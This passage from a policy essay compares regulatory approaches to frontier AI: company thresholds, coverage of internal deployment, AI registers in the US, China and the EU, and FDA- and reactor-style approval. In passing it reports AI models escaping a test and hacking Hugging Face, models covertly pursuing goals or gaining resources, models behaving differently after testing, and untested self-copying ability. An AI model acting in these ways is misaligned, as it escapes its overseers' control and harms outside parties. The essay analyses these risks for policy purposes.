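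Covering the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Models keep changing after release, so a rule that applies to each new model invites disputes over whether each update counts as one. A company-based rule can instead require reports at fixed intervals and before any decision likely to add substantial capability, whether or not the company calls the result a new model.

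One objection is that developers could avoid coverage by splitting into subsidiaries that each spend too little to count. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* mentions a similar worry that companies could restructure to stay under California's revenue threshold. The problem looks manageable because banking law already has tests for common control, California counts the revenue of affiliates, and a regulator watching ten firms would probably notice if one of them split up.

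Small firms are much harder to cover. A start-up that distils a leading model, or retrains an open-weight one on dangerous biology, might spend only a few million dollars and stay far below the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that for risky systems behind the frontier "we do not have any very good answer". They suggest making infrastructure more resilient, and think that strict limits on possessing powerful models might become necessary but would threaten personal liberty. Their proposal therefore works only while dangerous abilities remain expensive. As costs fall, a fixed compute threshold covers too many developers, and a fixed spending threshold misses more of the ones that matter.

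California's law combines thresholds for developers with thresholds for models (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Ball and Ramakrishnan accept such combinations as a sensible intermediate step. But revenue and spending tests can give very different results. A laboratory that raises several billion dollars and trains an enormous model but sells nothing would fall outside California's large-developer tier, which depends on revenue, and still meet the $1 billion spending test.

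### Models that never reach the market

A laboratory like that would also escape any rule that begins at public release. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that companies will first use their most advanced systems internally. AI research is among the most valuable work such a system can do, so a leading company could use its best model to extend its lead and have less reason to sell access. Stix and colleagues mainly fear that a model covertly pursuing its own goals might gain resources while helping to build its successors, or that a company might accumulate great power before the public or the government knew about it.

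Much of this was speculation in 2025, but by the summer of 2026 there was a case of harm before release. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI, which had opposed California's SB 53, then asked the state to strengthen it.

Regulators in other high-risk sectors often step in before there is a product to sell. Stix and colleagues reviewed the literature on pathogens and toxins, new chemicals, new pesticides, experimental reactors, experimental aircraft, drugs and medical devices. They concentrated on pathogens, chemicals and pesticides, whose harms seemed closest to AI's in speed, scale and irreversibility. They repeatedly found requirements to assess and reduce risks under some form of oversight, share safety-critical information with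 selected parties, and limit access within the organisation.

In American law, these duties can begin before anything is sold. The Federal Select Agent Program's rules apply to a laboratory that merely possesses a listed pathogen. A company that wants to test an unregistered pesticide on more than ten acres generally needs an experimental use permit. The maker of a new chemical must notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before commercial manufacture, although small quantities for research are exempt. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before it flies and may not carry paying passengers. A university's research reactor needs a federal licence even though it supplies no electricity to the grid.

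These rules support covering internal deployment, but not every internal experiment. The chemical and pesticide rules place few restrictions on small, contained trials and become stricter as the quantity or the exposed area grows. A comparable AI rule might exempt a brief test on an isolated machine but cover a model that hundreds of employees use or that can reach the internet. The Hugging Face breach suggests that a developer's claim that a test is isolated shouldn't be enough to exempt it.

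Existing laws may already cover some internal use. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU, and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. A few mention internal use explicitly, which is safer because ambiguous wording invites litigation.

### When employers decide whether a law applies

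New York City already has a law under which employers decide for themselves whether they are covered. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, post the results and notify applicants. Coverage depends on how an employer uses the tool. A tool is covered if its score is the only factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrules conclusions that people reached by other means. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different legal duties, and only they know how much weight they give the score.

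For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students investigated 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each to look for the required documents as a job applicant would. The search and follow-up emails found 18 employers with a posted audit and 13 with a notice to applicants, including 11 with both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had a notice.

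The study can't show how many of the roughly 95 per cent of employers without a public audit broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition, or might have commissioned an audit and kept it private. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool wasn't covered. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the rest are breaking the law. The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the percentages may not hold for the whole city, but this doesn't affect the point about the definition.

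The published audits were suspiciously good. Of 386 measurements comparing how different groups fared, only nine fell below 0.8, the ratio below which American regulators traditionally begin to suspect discrimination. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding a bad result makes financial sense, because the fine for not posting is at most $547,500 a year, while publishing it could help plaintiffs in a much larger discrimination suit.

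Public audits remained scarce. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 44 in a search through early November 2024. The city's enforcement agency relied on complaints and did little to make up for the shortage. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the agency's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had particular trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing, according to a summary republished by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). A technology vendor's article, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 among the same companies.

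Compute thresholds have some of the same weakness. JD Supra's guide tells companies to list their own models, estimate the operations and work out whether California's law covers them. Outsiders can check a listed company's revenue in its accounts, but they can only estimate its training compute. A legislator could reduce this weakness by requiring every AI developer above some easily checked size either to accept coverage or to sign a statement that it is exempt, with the calculation attached and a penalty for lying. If New York had had a similar rule, each of the 373 employers without a posted audit would have had to explain why in writing.

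## Setting up a register

Once legislators have decided whom to cover, the lightest duty they can impose is registration. A register lets an authority see who is building advanced models. After an accident, inspectors can start by looking up whose model was involved and whom to contact. Over time, legislators can also use the entries as evidence for later rules. For example, before deciding whether to impose stricter duties on open-weight models, they could check how many exist, how large they are and who makes them.

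Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly made an early case for a US register in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023). They wrote that policymakers at the time knew only what companies had chosen to disclose, and that companies could only guess what their competitors had. They also expected a register to separate scrupulous developers from the rest. Nearly everyone who meant no harm would file, so a firm that avoided filing would merit attention from law enforcement. This is plausible only if the authority has another way to discover that the firm exists.

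### What existing registers collect

The older registers that an AI register could copy require very different amounts of work. American drug manufacturers, repackers and relabellers register each establishment with the FDA and list its products and activities. The result is little more than a directory, useful mainly for knowing where to send inspectors. The EU's chemicals register, under REACH, requires much more. Companies must supply each substance's identity, uses, and safety and toxicological data, and may have to run new tests. Companies that sell shares to the American public file audited accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission, along with a description of their business and its main risks, and their chief executives must personally certify the annual reports.

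These registers also differ in who can read them. Investors can read nearly all of a securities filing, because its purpose is to inform them. According to McKernon and colleagues, the public can see how a chemical is classified and labelled, but not its full composition or manufacturing process. The International Atomic Energy Agency restricts most of its nuclear material database to authorised staff and member states, because knowing where the material is would help a thief or saboteur. The designer of an AI register therefore has to decide early whether developers should report only what they already know or do new work, and who may read what they report.

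### The 2024 proposal

McKernon, Hadfield and colleagues published a detailed design for an AI register in September 2024. Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it.

The developer, which would have to be a legal entity, would file the registration. It would have to register any model that exceeds at least one of several thresholds. These would be set just beyond the models of early 2024, with a lower compute threshold for models that specialise in dangerous fields such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

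Developers would register a model before releasing it to the public. Drug companies register earlier, before clinical trials, and nuclear operators register from the design phase. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model could cause harm before release, if someone steals it or it escapes control during testing, but they chose release as the deadline because early entries would be less reliable and many experimental models never reach the public. After the Hugging Face breach, that deadline looks too late. Requiring a short notice before internal use and a full entry before release would solve much of this problem with little extra burden.

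The entry would identify the developer and give an emergency contact. It would describe the model's size, architecture, training data, training compute and hardware, and state whether the weights, code or data are open. The developer would also explain in plain language what the model is for, how it protects the model from theft, and how it monitors the model after release. Developers already have nearly all of this information.

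McKernon and colleagues would have developers report the results of any safety tests they had run, but would not require particular tests, because in 2024 few were good enough to standardise. This discourages developers from testing, the same problem Ball and Ramakrishnan saw in capability triggers. Requiring developers to list the tests they have not run would at least make omissions visible.

Developers would confirm or correct their entries twice a year, because McKernon and colleagues considered yearly updates too slow and quarterly ones too burdensome. The US Commerce Department had just proposed quarterly reports, but the rule was not yet final when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

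Similar versions of a model could share one "family" entry. A new version would need its own full entry if it exceeded the family's previous maximum size, compute or training data by about 20 per cent, or showed a comparable jump in a dangerous ability. If the authority compared each version only with the one before, four successive increases of 19 per cent would double the compute (1.19⁴ ≈ 2) without triggering a full entry. Comparing each version with the last full entry would prevent this.

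The public could check only whether a developer had registered a particular model. The main penalty would work through business customers, who would have to use this check to confirm that any qualifying model they use is registered, or face fines themselves. American employers must already verify that their staff may work in the country, and pharmacies must verify that prescriptions for controlled drugs come from licensed practitioners. Developers that failed to register would also pay a daily fine or a percentage of turnover. The 2023 proposal would similarly make it illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model, and removal from the register would be the minimum penalty for inadequate or deceptive disclosure.

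Both proposals keep registration separate from licensing. McKernon and colleagues argue that licensing works in mature industries, where regulators understand the risks and know which precautions help, but that safety tests, security standards and incident reporting for AI were too immature for it in 2024. A licence would have slowed releases and angered developers while enforcing standards whose effects nobody understood well. Hadfield and colleagues describe registration as a foundation for any licensing regime that policymakers later find they need.

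The separation is hard to maintain. If using an unregistered model is illegal and the authority can remove a model from the register, the authority can in effect ban it. The statute would therefore have to require the authority to accept any complete and truthful entry, and let it remove entries only for false or missing information.

### China, where filing can amount to permission

China has two related procedures. Under rules announced in 2021, providers must register algorithms that generate content or could influence public opinion or mobilise people. According to McKernon and colleagues, providers have 10 days after publication to submit a self-assessment and basic facts such as their name and the field of application. Since the product is already public by then, this is registration in the ordinary sense.

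Providers of generative AI services for the public follow another procedure, applying through their local cyberspace authority for a national filing. A company whose application only calls a model that has already been filed needs just a local registration. Products already on the market must display the model's name and its filing or registration number prominently or on their details page, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*.

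The number of generative AI services filed in China has grown quickly. Cui (2025) reported in China Daily that 64 had been filed by December 2023 and 302 a year later. By the end of 2025 there were 748, plus 435 locally registered applications, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert counted 796 services and 481 applications at the end of February 2026. In *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, it reported another 72 services and 49 applications for March and April, which would bring the totals to 868 and 530.

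When a provider cannot offer a service to the public or list it in app stores until officials complete its filing, it needs their approval in practice. According to the legal guide Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), the authorities may take down public services that have not filed, especially those with many users or illegal content, and app stores must verify compliance before listing a service.

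China's experience shows that a government can process several hundred AI filings a year. It is weak evidence that a register makes advanced AI safer, because the totals don't show how many services never filed or what officials do with the information. McKernon and colleagues describe the register's main purpose as managing generative AI's influence on public opinion. The filing duty also doesn't cover models that a developer uses only internally.

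### The European Union's database

The EU's register covers particular uses of AI, such as in schools, policing and the management of workers. Under *Article 49* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, providers must register themselves and their high-risk systems before putting those systems on the market. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems. Article 71 provides for the database.

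Most entries will be public. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read, and their entries contain less information. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water, go into national registers.

The most useful part of the EU scheme is that providers must register a system that falls within a listed use even if they conclude that it isn't high-risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. New York's law on hiring tools has no such requirement.

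Early drafts of a package of amendments would have dropped that requirement, according to the law firm Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines*. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps it but shortens the entry. Providers no longer have to list the countries where the system is available or summarise their grounds for considering it exempt. They must still document their assessment and give it to national authorities on request. The public will therefore see which exemption a provider relies on but not the provider's reasoning, which an outsider would need to challenge the exemption.

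The amendments also left the timetable inconsistent. They postponed the main duties for the listed uses to 2 December 2027 but did not move Article 49, which took effect on 2 August 2026. Yet the database will not open until the second half of 2027 (Henning, 2026, *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, Euractiv). Companies may therefore have to register in a database that doesn't exist yet. They can argue that they have nothing to register for now, because the rules defining high-risk systems were also postponed.

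The database will have gaps even after it opens, because the Act will not apply to most high-risk systems already on the market before the main duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes. Critics quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, including a member of the European Parliament, fear that companies will rush risky systems onto the market before the deadline.

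Article 52 is closer to a register of frontier models. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the Act's upper compute threshold, or of learning that they will reach it. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk. The notice can therefore arrive during training, well before the deadline in the 2024 proposal.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

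The American state laws rely more on publication than on filing. The American Enterprise Institute says all three are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework on their websites for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and to review it every year. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model, covering, for example, its intended uses and any restrictions on it. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments in this report. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers must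 report serious incidents to the same office. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's law imposes similar publication duties and takes effect in January 2027. It sets up an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has followed the same general pattern.

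Publishing a framework lets journalists, researchers and competitors check what a developer has promised. But each framework is a long document in the developer's own format, so comparing two companies takes far more work than comparing two register entries.

The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a developer just above California's $500 million threshold, and 0.005 per cent for one with revenue of $20 billion. McKernon and colleagues point to EU data-protection law, which allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. The maximum fines for the same two companies would then be $20 million and $800 million.

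### How registers fail

A firm that never files is the hardest failure to detect from the register. It is found only when someone compares the register with another list, such as cloud contracts, chip sales or the products in an app store. Requiring customers to check that a model is registered helps, but McKernon and colleagues expect this to work mainly between businesses, since prosecuting every individual who chats with an unregistered model would waste public money. It also misses developers that use their models only internally, because they have no customers to do the checking.

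Entries also go out of date. An official may notice that nobody has confirmed an entry for a year, or that it describes a version users can no longer get. Confirming entries twice a year helps, though a busy compliance officer can do so without reading them. McKernon and colleagues also expect that developers will put all their models in one family to save paperwork. They propose holding every model in a family to the requirements for its most capable member, so grouping a modest model with a dangerous one would subject both to the stricter rules.

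Another danger is that nobody reads the entries. Developers may file on time for years before an accident reveals that the register already contained a warning. An obvious mistake that stays uncorrected for months, such as a compute figure a thousand times too large, would reveal the problem earlier. McKernon and colleagues would limit the register to facts that serve a stated purpose and have government staff run it, so that the staff gain expertise from reading the entries and can advise on policy. They oppose outsourcing much of the work, citing the failures of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and of Boeing in certifying its own aircraft. The authority could also question developers about randomly chosen entries, which would force its staff to read them.

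A register of every leading developer's methods and security measures would attract spies and thieves. The authority might never learn of a leak, or might learn of it only when a rival developer used a stolen technique. Under Hadfield and colleagues' proposal, developers would keep their models and training data, and the register would hold only descriptions. McKernon and colleagues would restrict access to approved officials and protect the system against physical and digital attacks. The safest approach is to collect fewer secrets. For example, McKernon and colleagues suggest that developers summarise successful attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. An entry could record how many attempts succeeded and how serious the consequences were, without explaining how to repeat the attempts.

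Open-weight models are the most difficult case. Someone can retrain a copy and offer it under another name, while the original developer's entry still describes a model that few people may be using. An inspector might notice that a popular service runs on an unregistered model. The register could identify exact copies by storing a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file of weights, but retraining changes the code. Regulators could require large hosting companies to declare which model each of their models derives from, which would cover many widely used copies, but there is no good way to track modified copies on private computers.

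### A sample entry

The model Heron 3 and its developer, Larkfield AI, are invented. The entry below mostly follows McKernon and colleagues' design, but adds when internal use began and which tests were not run.

| Field | Entry | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | No. 0047; Heron 3.0, by Larkfield AI, Inc. | Public |
| Contact | Registered address; emergency telephone line, staffed day and night | Authority |
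| Status | In internal use since 2 March 2027; public release planned for 1 June 2027 | Authority |
| Openness | Weights, code and training data all closed | Authority |
| Purpose | Writing, programming and research; customers may also build agents with it | Authority |
| Size and design | 800 billion parameters, all active for each token; predicts text from text and images | Authority |
| Training data | 30 trillion tokens from public websites, licensed books and computer code | Authority |
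| Training compute | 1.44 × 10²⁶ operations in the main run; 0.16 × 10²⁶ in later training | Authority |
| Hardware | 40,000 data-centre AI chips at one site in Ohio | Authority |
| Security | Encrypted weights; 14 employees have access; last outside security test in January 2027 | Authority |
| Test results | Completed 31 of 50 cyberattack exercises; gave novices some help with restricted biology questions before safeguards were added | Authority |
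| Tests not run | Ability to copy itself to other computers; planned for May 2027 | Authority |
| Monitoring | Software screens requests for misuse; staff review serious alerts within an hour | Authority |
| Last confirmed | 20 April 2027; next confirmation due by 20 October 2027 | Authority |

An official can check the main compute figure from the model's size and the amount of training data: 6 × (8 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 1.44 × 10²⁶. The official can also use the entry to ask Larkfield why its staff had been using Heron 3 for seven weeks without knowing whether it could copy itself to other computers.

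## How drug and reactor approval works, and how far it fits AI

An official who reads Larkfield's entry can ask about the missing test, but can't keep Heron 3 off the market until someone runs the test. The FDA has that power over new medicines, which is why people who want stricter AI rules so often ask for "an FDA for AI". Carpenter and Ezell (2024) complain in *An FDA for AI?* that the comparison has mostly been a vague metaphor. Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the agency. He and Ezell call the FDA's system for drugs approval regulation. The regulator requires a firm to run tests before it may take the next step, then uses the results to decide whether it may take it. Approval regulation differs from rules that only require tests or only restrict entry to a market, because it makes entry depend on the test results.

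### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A drug company begins with laboratory and animal studies. Before testing the drug in people, it must send the FDA its animal data, manufacturing details and a plan for each trial. The agency has 30 days to review them. It can impose a "clinical hold", for instance because volunteers would face unreasonable risk, although the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for patients, describes holds as rare. The trials in people have three phases.

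| Phase | Participants | Length | Main question | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | How much can the body tolerate? | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Is it safe enough in patients to justify a large trial, and how should that trial work? | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Does it help, and what less common harms does it cause? | 25 to 30% |

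Multiplying these rates suggests that 6 or 7 per cent of drugs get through all three phases. *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* (Beasley, 2026) puts the share of candidates that regulators approve at around 12 per cent. That would require about half the drugs in phase 3 to succeed, so the FDA's figure for that phase may be too low. On either estimate most candidates fail, and the industry pays for the failures. It spends about $140 billion a year on human trials.

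A company whose drug gets through testing can apply to sell it. In its guide, the FDA asks for adequate data from two large controlled trials. The application also covers manufacturing and includes a proposed label. The label describes the drug's uses, doses and risks for doctors, and much of this information comes from the trials. After approval, the agency can still order more studies, change the label or withdraw the drug.

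The trials are informative because they test whether one substance, at a set dose, helps people with one condition. Similar patients in a control group go without the drug, so a difference between the groups is probably due to it. Doctors may lawfully prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, so even the FDA doesn't examine every use of what it approves, though it knows which uses it has examined.

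### Licensing a reactor before anyone builds it

Reactor licensing relies on analysis because a meltdown cannot be studied in trials with volunteers, as a drug's effects can. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, last reviewed in 2022, describes two main routes. In the older one, a company applies for a construction permit with a preliminary safety analysis report. The report covers the design, the site, hypothetical accidents, and the features that would prevent those accidents or limit the damage. NRC staff check the design against the regulations, an independent committee of advisers reviews it, and a licensing board holds a public hearing.

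The permit allows the company to build the plant but not to run it. To get an operating licence, the company submits a final safety analysis and a set of technical specifications, which include the plant's safety limits. The standard throughout is "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", which the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2024) identifies as the basis for all the commission's reactor licensing.

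The newer route combines the two permissions. The licence lists the inspections and tests the company must carry out and the results it must achieve, and the plant may not operate until the commission has verified them. Lawmakers could adapt this arrangement to AI more easily than the safety analysis. A developer can't calculate how an untrained model will behave, but an authority could let the developer start training on condition that the finished model passes tests both sides agreed on beforehand. Agreeing on the tests early would make it harder for the developer to argue for easier ones after spending heavily on the model.

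### How the FDA got its veto

Congress gave the FDA its powers in stages. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 set standards for purity and labelling and let the government remove offending products, but companies could sell most drugs without prior review. In 1937 a Tennessee manufacturer wanted a version of the foul-tasting antibacterial sulfanilamide that children would swallow. It mixed the drug with diethylene glycol, a sweetish liquid used as antifreeze, and did not test the mixture for toxicity on animals or people. When patients began to die, the company tried to recall the medicine without telling anyone it was poisonous. More than 100 people died, most of them children (Tutt 2017, *An FDA for Algorithms*). The following year Congress required companies to submit new drugs for review before sale.

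The 1938 law let doctors give an unapproved drug to any number of patients as long as they called it an experiment, a gap that AI lawmakers should notice. The American company that applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in 1960 had already distributed it widely on this basis, and promoted it for nausea in pregnancy without having tested that use. The FDA held up approval for a year because the company's claims did not match the results of even the crudest animal trials. During that year, it became known that thalidomide harmed unborn children. The drug disabled thousands of children worldwide but only a handful in the United States, where the injuries resulted from its distribution as an experiment.

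In 1962 Congress put controls on human drug trials and required proof that a drug works. An AI law that applied only to public release would recreate the gap that the trial controls addressed, because a developer could give an unexamined model to thousands of employees and selected customers as a preview.

### What a veto costs and what it buys

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman made the classic case against the 1962 rules. He found that the number of new drugs reaching American patients each year had fallen by more than half, and estimated that patients lost more by going without good drugs than they gained by avoiding useless ones. Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that thalidomide had made drug companies more cautious everywhere. In 1978, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas tried to separate these causes by comparing the United States with Britain, which did not yet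 demand proof of effectiveness. The number of new drugs for a given amount of research fell steeply in both countries during the 1960s, but about twice as steeply in the United States. The rules therefore probably caused some, but not all, of the decline.

The number of new drugs doesn't measure how the rules changed the evidence about them. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), an early draft of Carpenter's paper with Ezell, gives two reasons to expect better evidence when a regulator can veto a product. First, a regulator usually wants stronger proof than a company would demand of itself, so the company runs more tests. Second, a company with other drugs in development will soon face the same regulator again, so it has a reason to behave well even when its current products are profitable.

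A made-up example shows the first effect. Suppose a company believes that its product has a 60 per cent chance of being safe and would sell it on those odds, while the regulator insists on 95 per cent. A safe product passes a certain test 95 per cent of the time, and a dangerous one 20 per cent of the time. One pass raises the chance that the product is safe to 88 per cent:

(0.6 × 0.95) ÷ (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.88

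A second, independent pass raises it to 97 per cent. The company runs two tests where it would otherwise have run none. But about one safe product in ten will fail at least one, and those lost products are part of the cost Peltzman was trying to measure.

Companies' behaviour after approval, when they no longer need the regulator's permission to sell, gives some support to Carpenter's argument. He and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later the companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. Some of the other 59 may have needed longer, but a company that left so much work unfinished before approval could not have sold its drug. The finding also supports a complaint about the FDA's faster approval routes. Marks, in *Automating FDA Regulation*, reports critics' view that these routes accept weaker evidence at first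 in exchange for closer scrutiny later, which works badly if companies don't do the later studies.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) applies the argument to AI. The institute, which is critical of the technology industry, points out that rich companies can treat fines as a routine expense, whereas a drug company can't sell a drug without approval. It also credits the FDA with much of our knowledge of how drugs work, since companies had to do the research to get approval.

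The second incentive, the need to keep a regulator's goodwill, could be stronger in AI than in drugs, because a leading model loses its lead so quickly that its developer always needs approval for the next one. The first incentive is less certain. The mathematical models behind Carpenter's argument assume that the regulator sees every experiment. That is nearly true of drug trials, which need the FDA's clearance before they start and involve hospitals and outside scientists. An AI developer can run a test fifty times overnight and submit only the best result. A veto would reward this practice unless developers had to declare their tests in advance and hand over all the results.

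### Where AI fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell, writing in 2024, argue that drug approval depends on conditions that AI does not fully meet. A drug regulator can identify the product and the firm, knows roughly what might go wrong and how to measure it, and can find out whether a firm is developing or testing something. The industry is also small enough to watch. Some of their points about where AI falls short now look stronger than others.

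Because so many people can modify an AI model, a regulator has trouble deciding what counts as a new product and pooling evidence about the model. The FDA can combine reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule, whereas reports about an AI model may concern dozens of variants.

This problem has grown. A drug company might finish phase 1 in just over three months. In about the same time, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 (late June 2026) and its head of safety systems discussed the shortcomings of GPT-6.1 Astra (by early October), according to *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

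Carpenter and Ezell also distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. In the first, which the economist Frank Knight described in 1921, people can list the possible harms but can't put probabilities on them. In the second, they can't even list the harms. Drug reviewers rarely face either kind for long. They know, for example, that many drugs strain the liver, and have standard ways to measure the damage. AI testers can look only for dangers that somebody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare them with the people who ran stress tests on financial institutions before 2008 and did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave well during a test and differently afterwards.

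They considered this perhaps the most important obstacle, and it remains one. AI tests are now good enough to stop a release. IT之家 reports that OpenAI shelved its newest model after tests raised doubts about whether it followed instructions and kept within its permissions. But failing a test is much more informative than passing one. A regulator could refuse a model for a fault that testers had found, but could not say how safe an approved model was, because experts still have no agreed measure of catastrophic risk.

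The third difficulty is that the risks can spread. Few people would bother to steal a drug that failed its trials, but someone may well steal or imitate a failed model, which is why Carpenter and Ezell ask whether large training runs or data centres should need approval too. They did not have the evidence of the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's models harmed another company during a test. People in drug trials have agreed to take a risk, and their bad reactions rarely harm anyone else. An authority that required AI trials would also have to protect people outside them.

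Risks can also cross borders, so a country that refuses to approve an AI system is only partly protected from it. Carpenter and Ezell think international agreement matters more for AI than for drugs. Drug history gives some hope that countries will not keep their rules lax to attract business. European countries long had laxer rules than the United States but then tightened them, and many observers now consider Europe the stricter of the two. That took decades, however, during which each country could keep foreign pills out of its pharmacies far more easily than it could keep out a downloaded model.

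Finally, too many organisations may be involved in an AI system. The business that deploys a model often didn't train it, and may lack the expertise or access to test it properly. Drug regulators get help from doctors, who decide which patients take which drugs and can lose their licences for prescribing badly. AI has no comparable profession, and no inspectorate on the scale of banking's, where US government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022.

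### When approval might still work

Carpenter and Ezell think approval becomes more plausible if training stays so expensive that only a few firms can do it, and if the companies that supply the computing power can tell when a large training run is under way. These conditions hold fairly well for the most advanced models in 2026, but they may not for long. Epoch AI expects the number of models above California's compute threshold to rise steeply by 2030, and a distilled copy of a leading model may not need a large training run.

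They also hope that regulators can learn from lighter rules first. The FDA inspected drugs already on sale for 32 years before it could review them before sale, and it took another 24 years before it could demand proof that they worked. During that time, pharmacologists and statisticians were improving their methods. Registers, incident reports and better tests could similarly prepare regulators for AI approval, and the new state laws have begun to provide some of these.

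The plan's proponents admit that a country may not be able to recover from the worst harms, and so couldn't learn from them. The FDA's patience also led to deaths in 1937, and the products it regulated stayed the same for years. Waiting for AI tests to mature makes sense only if the authority can act quickly in the meantime against a model that has shown a specific danger.

### What the advocates want to copy

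People who call for an FDA for AI want to copy different parts of the agency. Tutt, an American government lawyer writing before ChatGPT, had in mind software that drives cars, assists surgeons or runs power grids. The agency he proposed would classify algorithms and set standards for them, but only the most dangerous would need its approval. To get approval, developers would have to show that the software was safe and effective for its intended use, and that they had taken adequate steps against misuse.

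Approving an AI system for an intended use copies the drug trial, which tests a fixed question. This approach suits driving software, the example Tutt (2016) used in an earlier summary of the idea, because a regulator can count crashes. It works badly for a chatbot, whose intended use covers almost anything. Tutt's reply to people who thought it was too soon for an agency has held up better. He warned that progress might be so fast that "too soon" would become "too late" with hardly any time in between.

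*Safe before sale* (2023), from the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, used the FDA's rules for the riskiest medical devices as its model, a closer comparison for software. The institute interviewed 20 experts and reviewed the literature. It proposed that developers notify regulators before large training runs, submit to outside audits, and get approval before putting a general-purpose model on the market. High-risk applications would need a second approval. It also called for a regulator as well resourced as those in other safety-critical industries, such as Britain's nuclear regulator, with about 700 staff and £90 million a year.

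The institute acknowledged that an approval process for AI like the FDA's might miss unexpected abilities or risks to society as a whole, because the FDA examines devices in narrow settings. It also said the cost of compliance could entrench the biggest firms.

The AI Now Institute (2024) disagrees about where approval should apply. It thinks the FDA's method works best for a finished application, which has a purpose someone can test, and doubts that anyone can list all the harms of an underlying model in advance. AI Now is surely right about a tool that reads X-rays. But if a model can help people make a pathogen, every application built on it may offer the same help, and it would make little sense to test each one separately for that danger. The Ada Lovelace Institute's two approvals would deal with both cases, provided the first covered only a short list of dangerous abilities and the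 second covered the rest.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, is the most prominent recent advocate of an FDA-style process. His call for one in a podcast on 6 October 2026 attracted wide attention, including from Shibu (2026) in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*. Hinton wants AI companies to convince a regulator before release, as drug companies do. He put the cost to drug companies at around a billion dollars. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) adds that he had recently attended a closed briefing for US senators and that he opposes letting companies judge their own products. He guessed that only a year or two remained before the situation became much worse, which he called speculation.

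Hinton is mainly asking to move the burden of proof to the developer. This is the easiest part of drug approval to defend, since the developer knows most about its model and profits from selling it. The billion-dollar cost is harder to defend, because a developer with $20 billion in revenue could pay it out of three weeks' sales, while a start-up could not pay it.

The critical essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* makes a similar point about small firms and open-source developers. It also argues that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a treatment, because so much of the economy might benefit from the model. This is Peltzman's argument on a larger scale. AI's many uses do make delay more harmful, but a serious fault in such a model would spread as widely as its benefits. The harm from delay also depends on how long it lasts, and an AI review need not take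 as long as a drug trial, which has to wait for patients to get better or worse.

### What carries over

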